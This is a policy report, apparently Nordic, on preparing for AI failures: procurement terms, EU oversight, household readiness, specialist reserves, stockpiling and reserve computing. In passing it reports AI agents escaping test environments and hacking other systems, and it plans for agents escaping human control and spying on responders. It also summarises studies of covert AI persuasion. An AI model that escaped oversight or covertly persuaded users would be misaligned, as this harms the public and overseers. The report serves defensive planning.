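Many of the firms most important to a country's AI plan are based abroad. A Finnish agency can fine a Finnish software company that refuses to answer its questions, but it would have trouble collecting a fine from a California developer with no office in Finland. Nordic systems have always depended on imports, but the importer of fuel or grain is usually a local company that the state can penalize. Stored fuel also remains usable if the foreign supplier stops deliveries, whereas a hosted AI model stops working as soon as its provider cuts off access.

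Procurement is the quickest way to give firms duties, because a public buyer can require notice periods, access to older versions, incident alerts and help with switching in its next contract. If it buys through a local software vendor, it can make the vendor responsible for the whole service, including the foreign model inside it. The vendor then has a reason to arrange a second model. However, a contract can entitle the buyer to compensation for a broken promise, but it cannot make a developer restart a model.

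Small buyers also have little bargaining power. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded a tender under which EU institutions can buy up to €180 million of cloud services over six years (*Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement*, 2026). That is an average of at most €30 million a year, a modest sum for a large cloud company. The tender may have more influence through its standards, which other organisations can adopt. It rated providers from SEAL-0, for no sovereignty, to SEAL-4, for a supply chain that is European from chips to software, according to EU Reporter. Bidders needed only SEAL-2, which covers compliance with EU law. A hospital that copied this minimum could still depend on foreign technology, so it should set its own minimum according to how long it can manage without the service.

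Nordic governments could gain more influence over AI developers by agreeing on the same terms and refusing to buy critical services without them. A joint contract for several countries' hospitals would matter more to a developer than separate ones. But it could also lead all the hospitals to use the same model, exposing them to the same faults, unless it required at least two independent suppliers.

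EU law reaches further than procurement because it can impose duties across the whole European market. In finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to have exit plans for critical technology suppliers, and it allows European supervisors to designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Banks can keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The EU could extend this approach to AI models that hospitals, power companies and emergency services rely on, with the five commitments as conditions.

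Enforcement would still be difficult. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, says that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the duty to report would be weakest for accidents like these.

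The Commission's strongest penalty, restricting a model's access to the market, would itself cause a loss of service, so a developer could reasonably doubt that the Commission would impose it on a widely used model. The threat is more believable if essential services can run without the model, so working fallbacks strengthen the EU's position with developers as well as protecting patients.

Domestic capacity offers the most control and takes the longest to build. Finnish authorities can inspect a data centre in Finland and call its staff, but if a foreign company owns it, that company may still decide which customers to serve. Control is greater when a domestic operator runs an open-weight model, because the original developer cannot switch it off. The operator then takes on duties the developer would otherwise have had, including fixing faults, and needs staff who can carry them out.

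The state could secure some of this capacity without owning it by using a capability reservation. The supply agency would pay a domestic data centre to reserve computing capacity for essential services, and the centre could use it for other work until a serious disruption. The agency's lawyers should check now whether it can sign such a contract for computing power, because the operator will need time to install the models and train its staff.

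## Giving citizens their roles

A contract can require a bank to keep a fallback ready, but its customers still need to buy food when card payments stop. The Nordic countries expect individuals to look after their own households for a while, and some people to serve, train or lend their professional skills. Countries would need the same people during an AI failure, partly for different tasks.

### How long households should manage alone

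Finland and Denmark ask people to manage for three days, and Sweden and Norway ask for a week. Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's online guide, recommends supplies for at least three days, and B.T.'s *DR sætter fokus på danskernes beredskab* (2026) gives the same figure for Denmark. Sweden's civil defence agency, MCF, asks for at least a week in *Basics of home preparedness*, and Norway's civil protection directorate, DSB, asks for a week in *How to contribute to Norway's emergency preparedness*. EU guidelines recommend 72 hours, according to Euronews' *Europe wants households ready for crises. What if you can't prepare?* (2026).

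All four countries recommend storing water and food, and the Swedish checklist adds a battery radio, cash and a paper list of phone numbers. These supplies are meant to let authorities ration help. DSB explains that municipalities and emergency services must first help people who cannot manage on their own, and the Danish Emergency Management Agency's leaflet gives the same reason. MCF promises only that society will have had a week to gather its resources, not that help will arrive on the eighth day.

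Surveys show how far households follow the advice. In October 2024 the Finnish National Rescue Association questioned 1,000 people in each of five countries. The Swedish figures come from 2,009 people surveyed for *Undersökning visar* (2025) by MSB (now MCF). The Norwegian figures come from 1,016 people surveyed for DSB's *Befolkningsundersøkelse om norske husholdningers bevissthet og atferd knyttet til egenberedskap* (2026). The Danish survey appears in *Under halvdelen af danskerne har taget "prepping" til sig*, published by the grocers' association DSK.

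| Country | Advice | What households report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | At least three days | About 80% have enough food, but fewer than a third have enough bottled water | Finnish National Rescue Association |
| Sweden | At least a week | 43% say they are ready for a week | MSB |
| Norway | A week | 47% feel fairly or well prepared for a week | DSB |
| Denmark | Three days | 40% have the recommended stock | DSK |

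The rows are not directly comparable, since a Swede who falls short of a week's supplies may have more at home than a Dane who meets the three-day target. But they show that lack of awareness is not the main problem. In Denmark, 95% of people know the advice to some extent, more than twice the share who have followed it.

People also overrate how prepared they are. In DSB's survey, 54% of Norwegian households had stored some drinking water. The Norwegian Consumer Council found almost the same share, but it also asked how much they had stored, and only 18% had the recommended 20 litres per person (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Bare én av fem nordmenn har nok vann til en ukes krise*, 2026). Researchers at Nofima, a food research institute, asked 825 people in one Norwegian region what was in their cupboards. Homes with two adults and children had nine litres of water on average, although even a family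 of three should have 60 (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Studie*). A ministry that wants to know whether people are prepared should therefore ask how much water and cash they have, not how prepared they feel.

### What an AI failure would ask of people

Losing an AI model would not by itself cut off tap water, so stored water matters most in the misuse scenario, where attacks reach the power supply. In the other three scenarios, citizens would need things that are cheaper to prepare but less familiar.

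People would need to pay and identify themselves without their usual digital services. The Consumer Council found that one in four Norwegians keeps no cash at home and that 44% use only one bank. In DSB's survey only 42% had cash, a difference that probably comes from how the two surveys worded the question. An account at a second bank protects well against a cyberattack on the first. It helps less in the shared malfunction scenario, because both banks may use the same faulty model to detect fraud, and then only cash works. In Sweden and Norway, banks also issue the most widely used digital identity, so a customer whom a bank locks out by mistake may be unable to log in to the tax office or a health service. A valid passport or identity card solves this only if a nearby office has staff who will check it in person.

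They would also have to use a second channel to confirm who is contacting them. AI can imitate a relative's voice or write a convincing message from a bank, so the safest response to an unexpected request is to end the call and ring a number obtained earlier. The paper phone list on the Swedish checklist is meant for when phones lose power, but it suits this purpose well because an attacker cannot change a number on paper. MCF suggests listing relatives, neighbours, the hospital, the municipality, the emergency services and the energy company. The method fails if nobody answers, so banks and agencies that tell customers to call back need enough staff to take the calls. Families can also agree on a question that only they could answer.

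Citizens may not know where to look for official information in a crisis. Only 33% of Norwegians told DSB that they knew where to find crisis information from their municipality, down from 41% a year earlier, and 14% knew whether it had a fixed meeting place. Finnish authorities send emergency warnings by radio, app, website and, if necessary, television, according to Suomi.fi, but fewer than half of Finns own a battery radio. Many people now put their questions to a chatbot, which may be down or giving wrong answers when they need it. Municipalities should tell residents in advance which two places to check, at least one of which should work without the internet.

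Finally, some people would need their neighbours' help. An older person may not be able to travel to a service point, and someone with poor eyesight may rely on an AI app to read letters aloud. DSB found that 87% of Norwegians would share their supplies with neighbours, although only 27% would do so to a large extent. The directorate also encourages everyone to have a *beredskapsvenn*, a friend to prepare with, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Norwegia* (2026). In an AI failure, that friend might lend money or help fill in a paper form.

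### Whether this shifts the burden

An obvious objection to asking households to prepare for AI failures is that developers build the models and companies and agencies choose to depend on them, but the public is then told to keep cash at home.

The Norwegian consumer director, Mette Fossum, makes a similar complaint about preparedness in general. She told Teknisk Ukeblad that there is a limit to what people can be expected to arrange themselves, and that it would be chaos if everyone needed their own plan. The Consumer Council wants the state to plan for emergency shops and pharmacies. Its survey (of 1,507 adults, according to Teige's *The Cost of Being Ready*) found that young people and those with little money were the least prepared. They are also the people a campaign is least likely to reach. Örebro University's *Household preparedness campaigns during times of uncertainty engage* describes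 Swedish research in which the people who engaged most with the state's advice were those already thought better able to cope without help.

Officials reply that self-reliance protects the vulnerable, because a family with its own food leaves more help for others. That is true but incomplete, and the advice is less rigid than critics suggest. The Danish Emergency Management Agency accepts that some people have small homes or tight budgets and tells them to do what they can. Most Norwegians also accept a share of the responsibility. When DSB surveyed them, 72% said they had a large responsibility for handling the consequences of a crisis, and 92% said national authorities did.

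But the reply works better for a storm than for an AI failure, where somebody made the product that failed. A fair division would leave individuals only the tasks that nobody else can do for them. For example, a bank cannot hang up on a fraudster for a customer, and calling back takes the customer only a minute. The bank should test its own fraud model, and a supervisor judging its fallback should not give it credit for the cash customers keep at home. The state has to cover people who cannot prepare. Norway's largest grocery group, NorgesGruppen, opened its first full-scale emergency shop in May and plans to equip more than 150 shops to keep working when power and networks fail. A household with no savings would benefit far more from shops that can still take payment than from another brochure about preparedness.

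### Duties to serve, and training

Some roles are compulsory. Sweden's total defence duty covers residents from the year they turn 16 to the year they turn 70. It can mean military service, civil duty in a particular task, or general national service, which for most people means continuing in their ordinary job. The government revived civil duty in 2024, starting with rescue services and electricity supply, and announced a further extension in September 2026, according to Regeringskansliet's *Civilplikten utökas och förmågan att snabbt ställa i ordning skyddsrum stärks* (2026). In MSB's survey, only 49% of respondents knew the duty's age range, but 76% said they would be willing to defend the country in a civilian role.

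Finland conscripts men, and its Emergency Powers Act lets the government impose a duty to work in the most serious emergencies. Suomi.fi's *Military conflicts and civil defence* describes the individual's role more broadly, including caring for Finnish society and taking part in democratic decisions. Norway conscripts both men and women, and Denmark trains some of its conscripts for rescue work.

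Most of these duties would be little use in an AI failure, because they apply only in war or when war threatens. Sweden, for example, can activate general national service only after the government raises the country's state of alert, which it would be unlikely to do over an AI outage. The Norwegian Civil Defence is a better precedent, because it calls up its conscripts, who number about 8,000, in peacetime to help the emergency services with floods and forest fires. A country that wanted to order people to help after an AI failure would need a similar peacetime power, limited to short periods and particular tasks.

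Other people volunteer. Sweden has 18 voluntary defence organisations, which train members for roles such as driver, radio operator and crisis staff. The public is barely aware of them. In Augur's *Kunskap om, och attityder till, Frivilligförsvaret* (2026), 319 people were asked which bodies belong to Sweden's total defence. Nobody gave the movement's collective name, and 9% named one of the organisations. In Finland, the National Defence Training Association runs voluntary courses under a 2007 law, including some on cybersecurity. Either country could add a short course on running a service without AI, covering tasks such as sorting paper applications or taking emergency calls with cards and maps.

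Finland has also trained its leaders in national defence courses since 1961. Each course brings together about 50 invited politicians, senior officials, executives, editors and heads of associations for about three and a half weeks. They study the country's defence and crisis planning and practise handling a crisis together. Shorter regional courses do the same for local leaders. Much of the benefit comes from participants getting to know each other, so that a hospital director, for example, knows which telecoms executive to call. The courses could include people whom Finland's official bodies leave out, such as the Nordic managers of cloud and AI companies. However, an invitation places no duties on a company, and the training can become outdated, since managers who attended in 2020 learned nothing there about AI agents.

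### Calling up specialists

The misuse scenario would exhaust the country's incident responders within days. Raieste and colleagues want Estonia to include reservists and volunteers when it plans its cyber workforce. A few places already have cyber units made up of reservists or volunteers.

The best-known volunteer cyber unit is Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit. It is part of the Estonian Defence League, a volunteer force under the Ministry of Defence that has its own act of parliament. The unit grew out of the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonian banks, media and government, and was formally established in 2011. Its few hundred members keep their civilian jobs, and authorities can ask them to help with both civilian and military systems. Most of the unit's publicly known work is training and exercises, so there is little evidence of how it would perform through weeks of real attacks.

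The American state of Michigan founded a smaller corps in 2013, with about 100 volunteers. At first the state could deploy them only after the governor declared an emergency, which did not happen in the corps's early years. A 2017 law removed that condition and protected volunteers from being sued for their work. In Finland, security professionals formed a looser group in 2020 to help health care providers during the pandemic. They called it KyberVPK, after volunteer fire brigades, but as a private initiative it had no special powers.

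Michigan's experience suggests that a Nordic unit should be available before anyone declares an emergency. Its members would also need security clearance, insurance and permission to see confidential data, none of which a hospital can arrange during an attack. Even then, a unit of 300 that sent out teams of five could help only 60 organisations at a time. The misuse scenario has hundreds under attack, so someone must decide in advance which to help first.

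A shared malfunction would call for specialists in the affected service rather than in cybersecurity. Suppose a benefits agency has to recheck 50,000 decisions and one person can recheck 50 a day. That is 1,000 days of work, or two working weeks for 100 people who know benefits law. Recently retired caseworkers would be ideal because they also remember how to do the job without AI. The agency could pay them a small retainer and bring them in for a few days each year to keep their access and knowledge current.

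Any such reserve has the weakness that its best members already have important jobs. Suppose a country's critical organisations employ 1,000 incident responders, and 240 of them also belong to its 300-member volunteer unit. The country then has 1,060 specialists in total, rather than 1,300. In a broad attack, the power company and the reserve would both need the same people at the same time.

Military planners know this problem. Finnish employers can ask the Defence Forces to leave key staff in their jobs in wartime, and Swedish employers can check whether an employee already has a wartime post. These arrangements may not cover a volunteer unit that works in peacetime. The remedy is to list each specialist once in a single register, with a first and a second assignment, and to limit how many the reserve may take from any one critical organisation. Recruiters could also look for people whose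 employers can spare them, such as university teachers, game developers and consultants between projects.

A reserve can still be useful despite double counting. A bank that has restored its systems may have ten responders with little to do while a nearby hospital has none, and a reserve gives the bank's responders a legal way to work at the hospital. Planners should treat the reserve mainly as a way to share specialists and assume that it adds few new ones.

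### Psychological resilience and persuasion by AI

Finland counts psychological resilience among its vital functions, and an AI failure would strain it in an unusual way because the damage would be harder to see than after a storm. After a shared malfunction, someone who has been refused a benefit may not know whether the decision was right, and in the misuse scenario people may doubt whether the voice on the phone is human. Norwegians already worry about this kind of threat. In DSB's survey, 53% were concerned about a cyberattack on control systems, more than about any other event.

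Information can cause anxiety. When Sweden sent its crisis brochure to every household in 2024, 39% of the people MSB surveyed felt worried, compared with 24% for the 2018 edition. The most common reaction both times, however, was a sense of responsibility. *Erfarenheter kan påverka hur vi tolkar Sveriges krisråd* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that past experience, language skills and life situation all affect how people receive the brochure.

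A hostile actor could try to exploit such worry with AI, and two large studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how well that would work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader without knowing which, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI model raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

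The models' advantage came from how much they wrote and how quickly. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held them to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Opinions moved more when a conversation contained more factual claims, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

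*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views when they hadn't asked for a debate. The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

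Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, a change small enough to be due to chance, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. Much of the difference arose because 40% of the covert group never came across the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people who did come across it also moved little, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

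The studies are consistent with each other because a chatbot can be very persuasive in a long conversation about the subject, but people seldom have such conversations in ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

A crisis could remove the main obstacle, though. During a payment failure, thousands of people might ask a chatbot whether their savings are safe, starting the kind of conversation that Velez and colleagues found to be rare. The effect fades over months, but that would help little because a belief needs to last only an afternoon for people to withdraw their money. This is an inference, since neither study involved a crisis, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than emptying an account.

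### What to tell the public

Authorities should try to answer people's questions before a chatbot does. If people are persuaded by the volume of information, a short appeal to stay calm will persuade fewer of them than a chatbot that offers thirty specific claims. Officials announcing a payment failure should say which banks it affects, what still works, when they will give the next update and how they know what they are reporting. Press officers cannot write fast enough to answer everyone, so an agency may want its own chatbot. It would have to draw only on approved information, identify itself as AI, and run on a model that the incident has not affected.

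Corrections are worth the effort even after a false story has spread. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. Instructing a model to give only accurate information also made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, which is a reason to ask developers what their chatbots will say in an emergency.

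Officials can check whether chatbots are misleading the public. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where outsiders can detect it. During a crisis, a government team could ask the most popular chatbots the same twenty questions every few hours, in each of the country's languages, and publish corrections when the answers are wrong. The team needs answers collected before the crisis for comparison.

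Warnings about fakes need some restraint, because if officials tell people that any voice or video may be false, some will stop believing real instructions too. Teaching people one habit, calling back on a known number, is more useful. The habit should apply to calls from the authorities as well, so a municipality that phones residents during a crisis should expect some of them to hang up and call the switchboard.

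## What to hold in reserve

A fallback can fail because it lacks something ordinary, such as diesel for a generator or a spare laptop. Nordic governments have long stored goods that markets might stop delivering in a crisis, mainly grain, fuel and medicines. These keep for months or years, and someone will usually buy the older stock. Much of what a country would want in an AI failure ages faster. Planners can copy the Nordic rules on who holds a stock, who pays for it and how to renew it, but not the long storage times.

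### What Finland stores, and who holds it

The Finnish Government set its current stockpiling targets in a 2024 decision (Statsrådet, 2024). State stores should hold enough grain to feed people for at least six months, and planners should base fuel stocks on a crisis lasting at least five months. The decision guides the authorities but does not bind them as a law would.

Finland holds more grain than the target. In December 2022 the National Emergency Supply Agency set out to add about two and a half months' worth to its six, and it ended up with nine months' worth in total, according to its *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed*. In April 2026 the agency again reported nine months of grain, along with at least five months of fuel, in *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain because of the war*.

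Finland does not store ready-made food on a large scale. The government considers this unrealistic because of the volume, the storage conditions and the short shelf life, so it tries to protect the food industry's ability to keep producing. The National Emergency Supply Agency likewise describes stockpiles as a way to buy time while businesses change their production. Both points apply to AI. A country cannot store next month's decisions on benefits, but it can keep in reserve what its agencies need to go on making them while they move to another supplier.

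The state owns some of the stocks, and the law makes firms hold others. Fuel importers must store two months of their average net imports (IEA, *Compulsory Stockholding of Imported Fuels*). Manufacturers and importers have had to store essential medicines since 1984 (Ravela, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2025, *Can a national storage obligation for medicines prevent shortages?*), and hospitals have a similar duty. From January 2027 the obligatory storage list will cover 1,372 products (Fimea, *List of products to be stocked as obligatory storage*). Firms can also sign contracts to store more than their business needs.

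The Finnish Government's 2026 proposal to amend the law on compulsory medicine stocks describes state stocks as a last resort, for when neither ordinary commercial stocks nor firms' reserves can supply the product.

Leaving stocks with firms keeps them close to the people who use them. Népszava's *Finnország minden válságra tartalékokat halmoz fel, az Európai Unió is tanulna tőle* describes farmers and cooperatives near Helsinki who help manage the state's reserves, including seed in a family's own granaries. But the reserve may be low when a crisis starts. In 2025 the medicines agency, Fimea, granted 406 permits to hold less than the required amount, 404 of them for temporary shortages. The stock is partly meant to cover such shortages, but using it would leave less for a second crisis soon afterwards.

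### Rotation

Companies keep Finland's stockpiles fresh by selling the oldest goods to ordinary customers and replacing them with new deliveries, so the quantity stays the same. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances*, all stockpiles sit within normal supply chains and consist of goods that firms can sell.

This works only if sales are fast enough. Suppose a medicine arrives with 24 months of shelf life and an importer must hold ten months' worth. Each package spends ten months in storage and leaves with 14 months remaining. If the importer then loses a hospital contract and its sales fall by half, the same stock takes 20 months to sell, and hospitals may refuse the last packages because they have four months left.

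The Finnish Government proposes to fix both parts of this problem by cutting the importers' requirement for antimicrobial medicines from ten months to eight, and by letting Fimea approve a smaller stock when a firm's sales drop sharply. The list of substances that firms must store also dates from 2012 and no longer fully matches current treatment. A list of AI reserves would be useless after 14 years without revision, so it needs a review date from the start.

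### How Finland pays

The stocks belong to a fund outside the state budget. Most of the fund's balance of about €2 billion is held in the stocks themselves, so it can also borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission (National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding*). Emergency stockpiling cost €40.0 million in 2025. Excluding capital costs, it cost €4.53 per resident, according to the agency's annual review.

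The fund's income comes from a fee on energy, which for years fell mainly on fossil fuels. As people used less of them, the income shrank. The National Emergency Supply Agency ran repeated deficits and gave up some measures it considered important. Since 1 April 2026 the fee has fallen mainly on electricity, where it rose from 0.013 to 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Caruna's *The strategic stockpile fee included in the electricity tax will increase*. A household that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year now pays €4.25 before VAT, up from 65 cents. The agency expects about €66 million from the fee in 2026 and €92 million in 2027.

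The new fee is a fairly good way to fund AI preparedness, because data centres pay it too. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would pay about €745,000. But an AI developer that serves Finnish customers from computers abroad pays nothing.

Firms that must stockpile medicine receive compensation for the capital this ties up, at the central bank's reference rate plus two percentage points. If the reference rate is 2.5%, a firm with €1 million of medicine receives €45,000 a year. The same formula would pay too little for computers. A firm can usually sell the medicine it rotates out of its stock at the normal price, but €1 million of servers that lose a quarter of their value each year would lose €250,000 in the first year. A state that wants firms to hold spare computers will have to cover that loss as well as the cost of capital.

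### Running down and rebuilding in Sweden and Norway

Sweden and Norway also had large stocks during the Cold War, but both then came to rely on open markets. Sweden had closed its emergency food stores by the early 2000s, and Norway closed its state grain stores in 2003.

Norway and Sweden are now rebuilding their grain reserves. Norway aims to have 82,500 tonnes of food grain by 2029, about three months' consumption. Under 2024 agreements with the state, four grain businesses own the grain and keep it available for the state to use. Sweden set aside about 575 million kronor in its 2026 budget for grain stores, starting in the north, which grows little grain. Finland never stopped stockpiling and already holds about nine months' consumption.

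The Swedish government has proposed requiring regions and municipalities to store medical supplies from 1 January 2027. Norway requires wholesalers that supply pharmacies to hold extra stock, and Denmark passed a law in 2024 requiring companies that sell certain critical medicines to keep a safety stock in the country, according to the Finnish Government.

Ending stockpiling saved money for about two decades, but rebuilding stocks is slow. Norway is allowing about five years to fill its grain stores, and an AI chip bought at the start of such a programme could be nearly obsolete by the end. A country therefore needs to start building an AI reserve before a crisis looks likely, and then keep it up to date.

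### What to store against an AI failure

The table lists eight possible reserves and matches them to the four planning scenarios. The lifetimes are rough planning figures.

| Reserve | Scenarios it helps with | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and offline payments | Misuse, shared malfunction | Years for cash; terminals need a check after each software update |
| Generator fuel | Misuse | About a year for untreated diesel |
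| Spare hardware | Misuse, loss of control | Three to five years; security software within weeks |
| Offline copies of registers | Misuse, loss of control, shared malfunction | Hours or days |
| Printed procedures | All four | Whenever the service changes |
| Trained staff | All four | Months without practice |
| Reserved computing capacity | Loss of service; also misuse, for cyber defence | A few years for chips; months for software |
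| Open-weight model on domestic machines | Loss of service, shared malfunction, sometimes loss of control | Three to six months |

Cash and offline card payments work in different failures. When a card terminal loses its connection, it can check the card's chip and PIN, store the purchase and send it to the bank later. That helps if an attack has cut the network. In the shared malfunction, the network still works but the bank's faulty fraud model refuses the payment, so the terminal doesn't switch to offline mode. Customers then need cash unless the bank turns the model off. Sweden's central bank and the payments industry set a deadline of 1 July 2026 for enabling people to buy food, medicine and fuel by card offline. Cash can fail too, since cash machines need power and a network, and shops may run out of change. Statsrådet treats both card and cash services as critical and wants national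 backups for them.

Generator fuel matters when an attack disrupts the power supply. Finland is equipping a network of shops to stay open in a power cut, with a trial in the Kymenlaakso region in 2026. The National Emergency Supply Agency pays for the generators and the shop owners cover the additional costs, according to Azernews. The agency is also working on generators for fuel distribution, because filling stations cannot pump diesel without electricity. A full tank is little use if nobody has tested the generator under load, or if five hospitals rely on the same company to deliver their second day of fuel.

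Spare hardware has become more useful and more expensive. An attack can leave thousands of computers unusable, and after a loss of control, responders may have to replace machines they no longer trust. An organisation could normally buy replacements within days or weeks, but demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce in 2026, and every laptop needs them. A hospital that needed 2,000 laptops in a week would be competing with every other victim for an already short supply.

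Hospitals can rotate spare laptops the way Finland rotates its grain reserves. New deliveries go into the store and the oldest unused machines go to staff, so the spares are never more than a year or so old. The store should include at least two makes, since a flaw in one manufacturer's software could disable the spares along with the machines in use. Someone also has to install security updates on the stored laptops.

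Copies of registers go out of date fastest. A nightly copy can miss up to a day of changes, which is tolerable for a population register but dangerous for a hospital's medication list. A greater danger is that the copy already contains the damage. In the loss-of-control scenario, agents have been loose for nine days before anyone hears of them, so a hospital that keeps only a week of copies may have no clean one. Hospitals should keep each daily copy for at least a month, on media that their networks cannot reach, and store the decryption keys separately. They also need to practise restoring the copies, because an untested copy may be incomplete.

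Printed procedures cost almost nothing and help in every scenario, including one in which responders suspect that an agent is reading their messages. They usually fail through neglect, because the phone numbers are old or a step requires logging in to the system that is down. Whoever changes a service should have to reprint its instructions before the change goes live. Trained staff are the other reserve that helps in all four scenarios, and regular manual work keeps their skills up.

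### Computing capacity and a domestic model

Computing capacity and a stored model should be reserved together, since neither is useful in a crisis without the other. In the long loss-of-service scenario, Nordic customers lose the leading AI models for three months. A domestic data centre would then stop some of its commercial work, load the stored open-weight model, connect the hospitals and agencies on a list agreed in advance, and check the model's answers before staff relied on them.

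Each step takes time. A reserve that needs two days to start would be useless in the 15-hour outage but valuable in the three-month one. Its software must also work without contacting a licence server abroad, which is easy to overlook.

The best open-weight models are probably good enough to make this realistic. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, though the gap may differ in other work.

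A six-month lag would matter little to a benefits agency that was content with the best closed model in June, but more to a cyber team whose attackers have newer models. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to how well a model reads a Finnish medical referral, so each agency should test the model on its own past cases.

A stored model falls further behind the best closed models over time. If it is six months behind when a country stores it, it will be about 18 months behind a year later. Replacing it every six months would keep the lag to a year or less, assuming the gap between open and closed models stays the same. The country should keep the old copy until the new one has passed its tests.

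A stored model may share a flaw with the model it replaces, particularly if its developer trained it on that model's output. It may contain a hidden fault, which will worry some governments more if the model comes from a country they do not trust. Attackers can also study the same files to learn how to mislead it. Storing two models from unrelated developers reduces the first two risks. If AI agents escape human control, a stored model from a different family might be one of the few AI tools responders still trust, provided it was downloaded before the escape and kept offline. A model from the same family as the escaped agents would have to stay switched off.

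### How large a reserve, and whether it pays

Planners measure a grain store in months because people use up the grain. Reserve computers can do a certain amount of work every hour for as long as they have power and spare parts, so the useful measure for them is the share of the normal load they can carry.

Suppose essential work, such as hospital referrals and cyber defence, normally uses 12% of a country's AI computing, and this need doubles in a crisis. The reserve must then cover 24% of the normal load. All other work, from advertising to routine office tasks, would have to wait.

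The 24% is enough only if all the reserved machines work. The National Emergency Supply Agency lists decentralised solutions among its lessons from Ukraine, and Finland's risk assessment includes a terrorist threat to data centres, so planners may want a reserve that survives the loss of one site. Two sites would each need the full 24%, or 48% in total, while three would each need 12%, or 36% in total. The size of the reserve also needs regular revision. If the country's use of AI doubles in a year and essential work keeps its share, the same machines will cover only half of what is needed.

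Whether the reserve is worth its cost depends on how likely the loss is. If the reserve costs €20 million a year and would avert a loss of €1 billion, it is worth paying for when the chance of that loss is above 2% a year (€20 million ÷ €1 billion). A 2% yearly chance means one such loss every 50 years on average, or roughly an 18% chance of at least one in a decade. Finland's spending on emergency stockpiling in 2025 was twice the €20 million assumed here.

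The €1 billion should include only losses that the reserve itself would prevent, and these are easy to overstate. If manual fallbacks would already prevent €600 million of the loss, the reserve averts only €400 million and the threshold rises to 5%, so better manual fallbacks make the reserve computers harder to justify. If the reserve also fails to start one time in four, it averts €300 million on average and the threshold is about 6.7%. Nobody can say with confidence whether the risk of a three-month loss of AI services is 2% or 7%, since none has happened.

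### The case against a computing reserve

That calculation is the first part of a good argument against buying a reserve of computers. Essential services need a fallback that works without AI anyway. Money spent on caseworkers and paper forms helps in all four scenarios, while reserved computers help mainly in one. The computers also lose value every month, and buying them during a chip shortage would raise prices for the same hospitals the reserve is supposed to protect.

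A reserve could make a country more fragile. A hospital director who knows that the state has a backup model may see less reason to keep staff who can sort referrals by hand. If the backup then turns out to have the same fault as the model it replaces, the hospital has no fallback.

Supporters can answer the objection about cost because a capability reservation does not require the state to own idle machines. The data centre's operator replaces the machines as they age, much as a grain company sells old grain and refills the store. The state would have to make sure that the operator had not promised the same capacity to someone else, such as a bank that counts it as its own backup.

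They can also point to work that people cannot do fast enough by hand. In the misuse scenario, AI agents attack hundreds of organisations at once, and no reserve of analysts could read every alert. In a long outage, a hospital could not count on buying capacity elsewhere, since customers with larger contracts would probably get it first.

The worry about fragility is harder to answer, but limiting the reserve to organisations that had passed a test of their non-AI fallback in the past year would reduce it. With that rule, a small reserve for cyber defence and a few services that cannot run by hand at the necessary scale seems worth buying. A reserve covering the full 24% does not, at least until ministries have measured how much of that work their staff could do without AI. Printed procedures, clean backups and spare laptops should come first, since a hospital without them could not use the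 reserved computers.

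## Declaring and directing the response to an AI emergency

Someone has to decide when to use fallbacks and reserves. That decision is fairly easy in a flood, because everyone can see the water. In an AI failure, officials may have to switch off a system that still seems to work, on little evidence, knowing that this will interrupt services. They need to know beforehand who receives the warning, who confirms it and declares how serious it is, who can order a shutdown, and who then keeps services running, informs the public and leads the recovery.

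### Who leads

Finland's competent authority principle, under which the body that runs a service also leads when it fails, mostly settles who directs the response to an ordinary crisis. It also works for the services that an AI failure disrupts, but it leaves nobody in charge of the model itself. In the shared malfunction scenario, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health would lead on benefits and hospital referrals and the Ministry of Finance on payments, but neither would be responsible for the model that caused the errors in both areas.

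One solution is to split the leadership. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Traficom, could lead on the technical side by dealing with the developer and the cloud operators and working out who is affected. The ministries would stay in charge of their own services. They will sometimes disagree with the centre, for example when the centre wants a model shut off and a ministry needs it for another day. The Prime Minister's Office already has a situation centre that works around the clock, so it is a natural place to settle such disputes. The plan should set a time limit for settling them.

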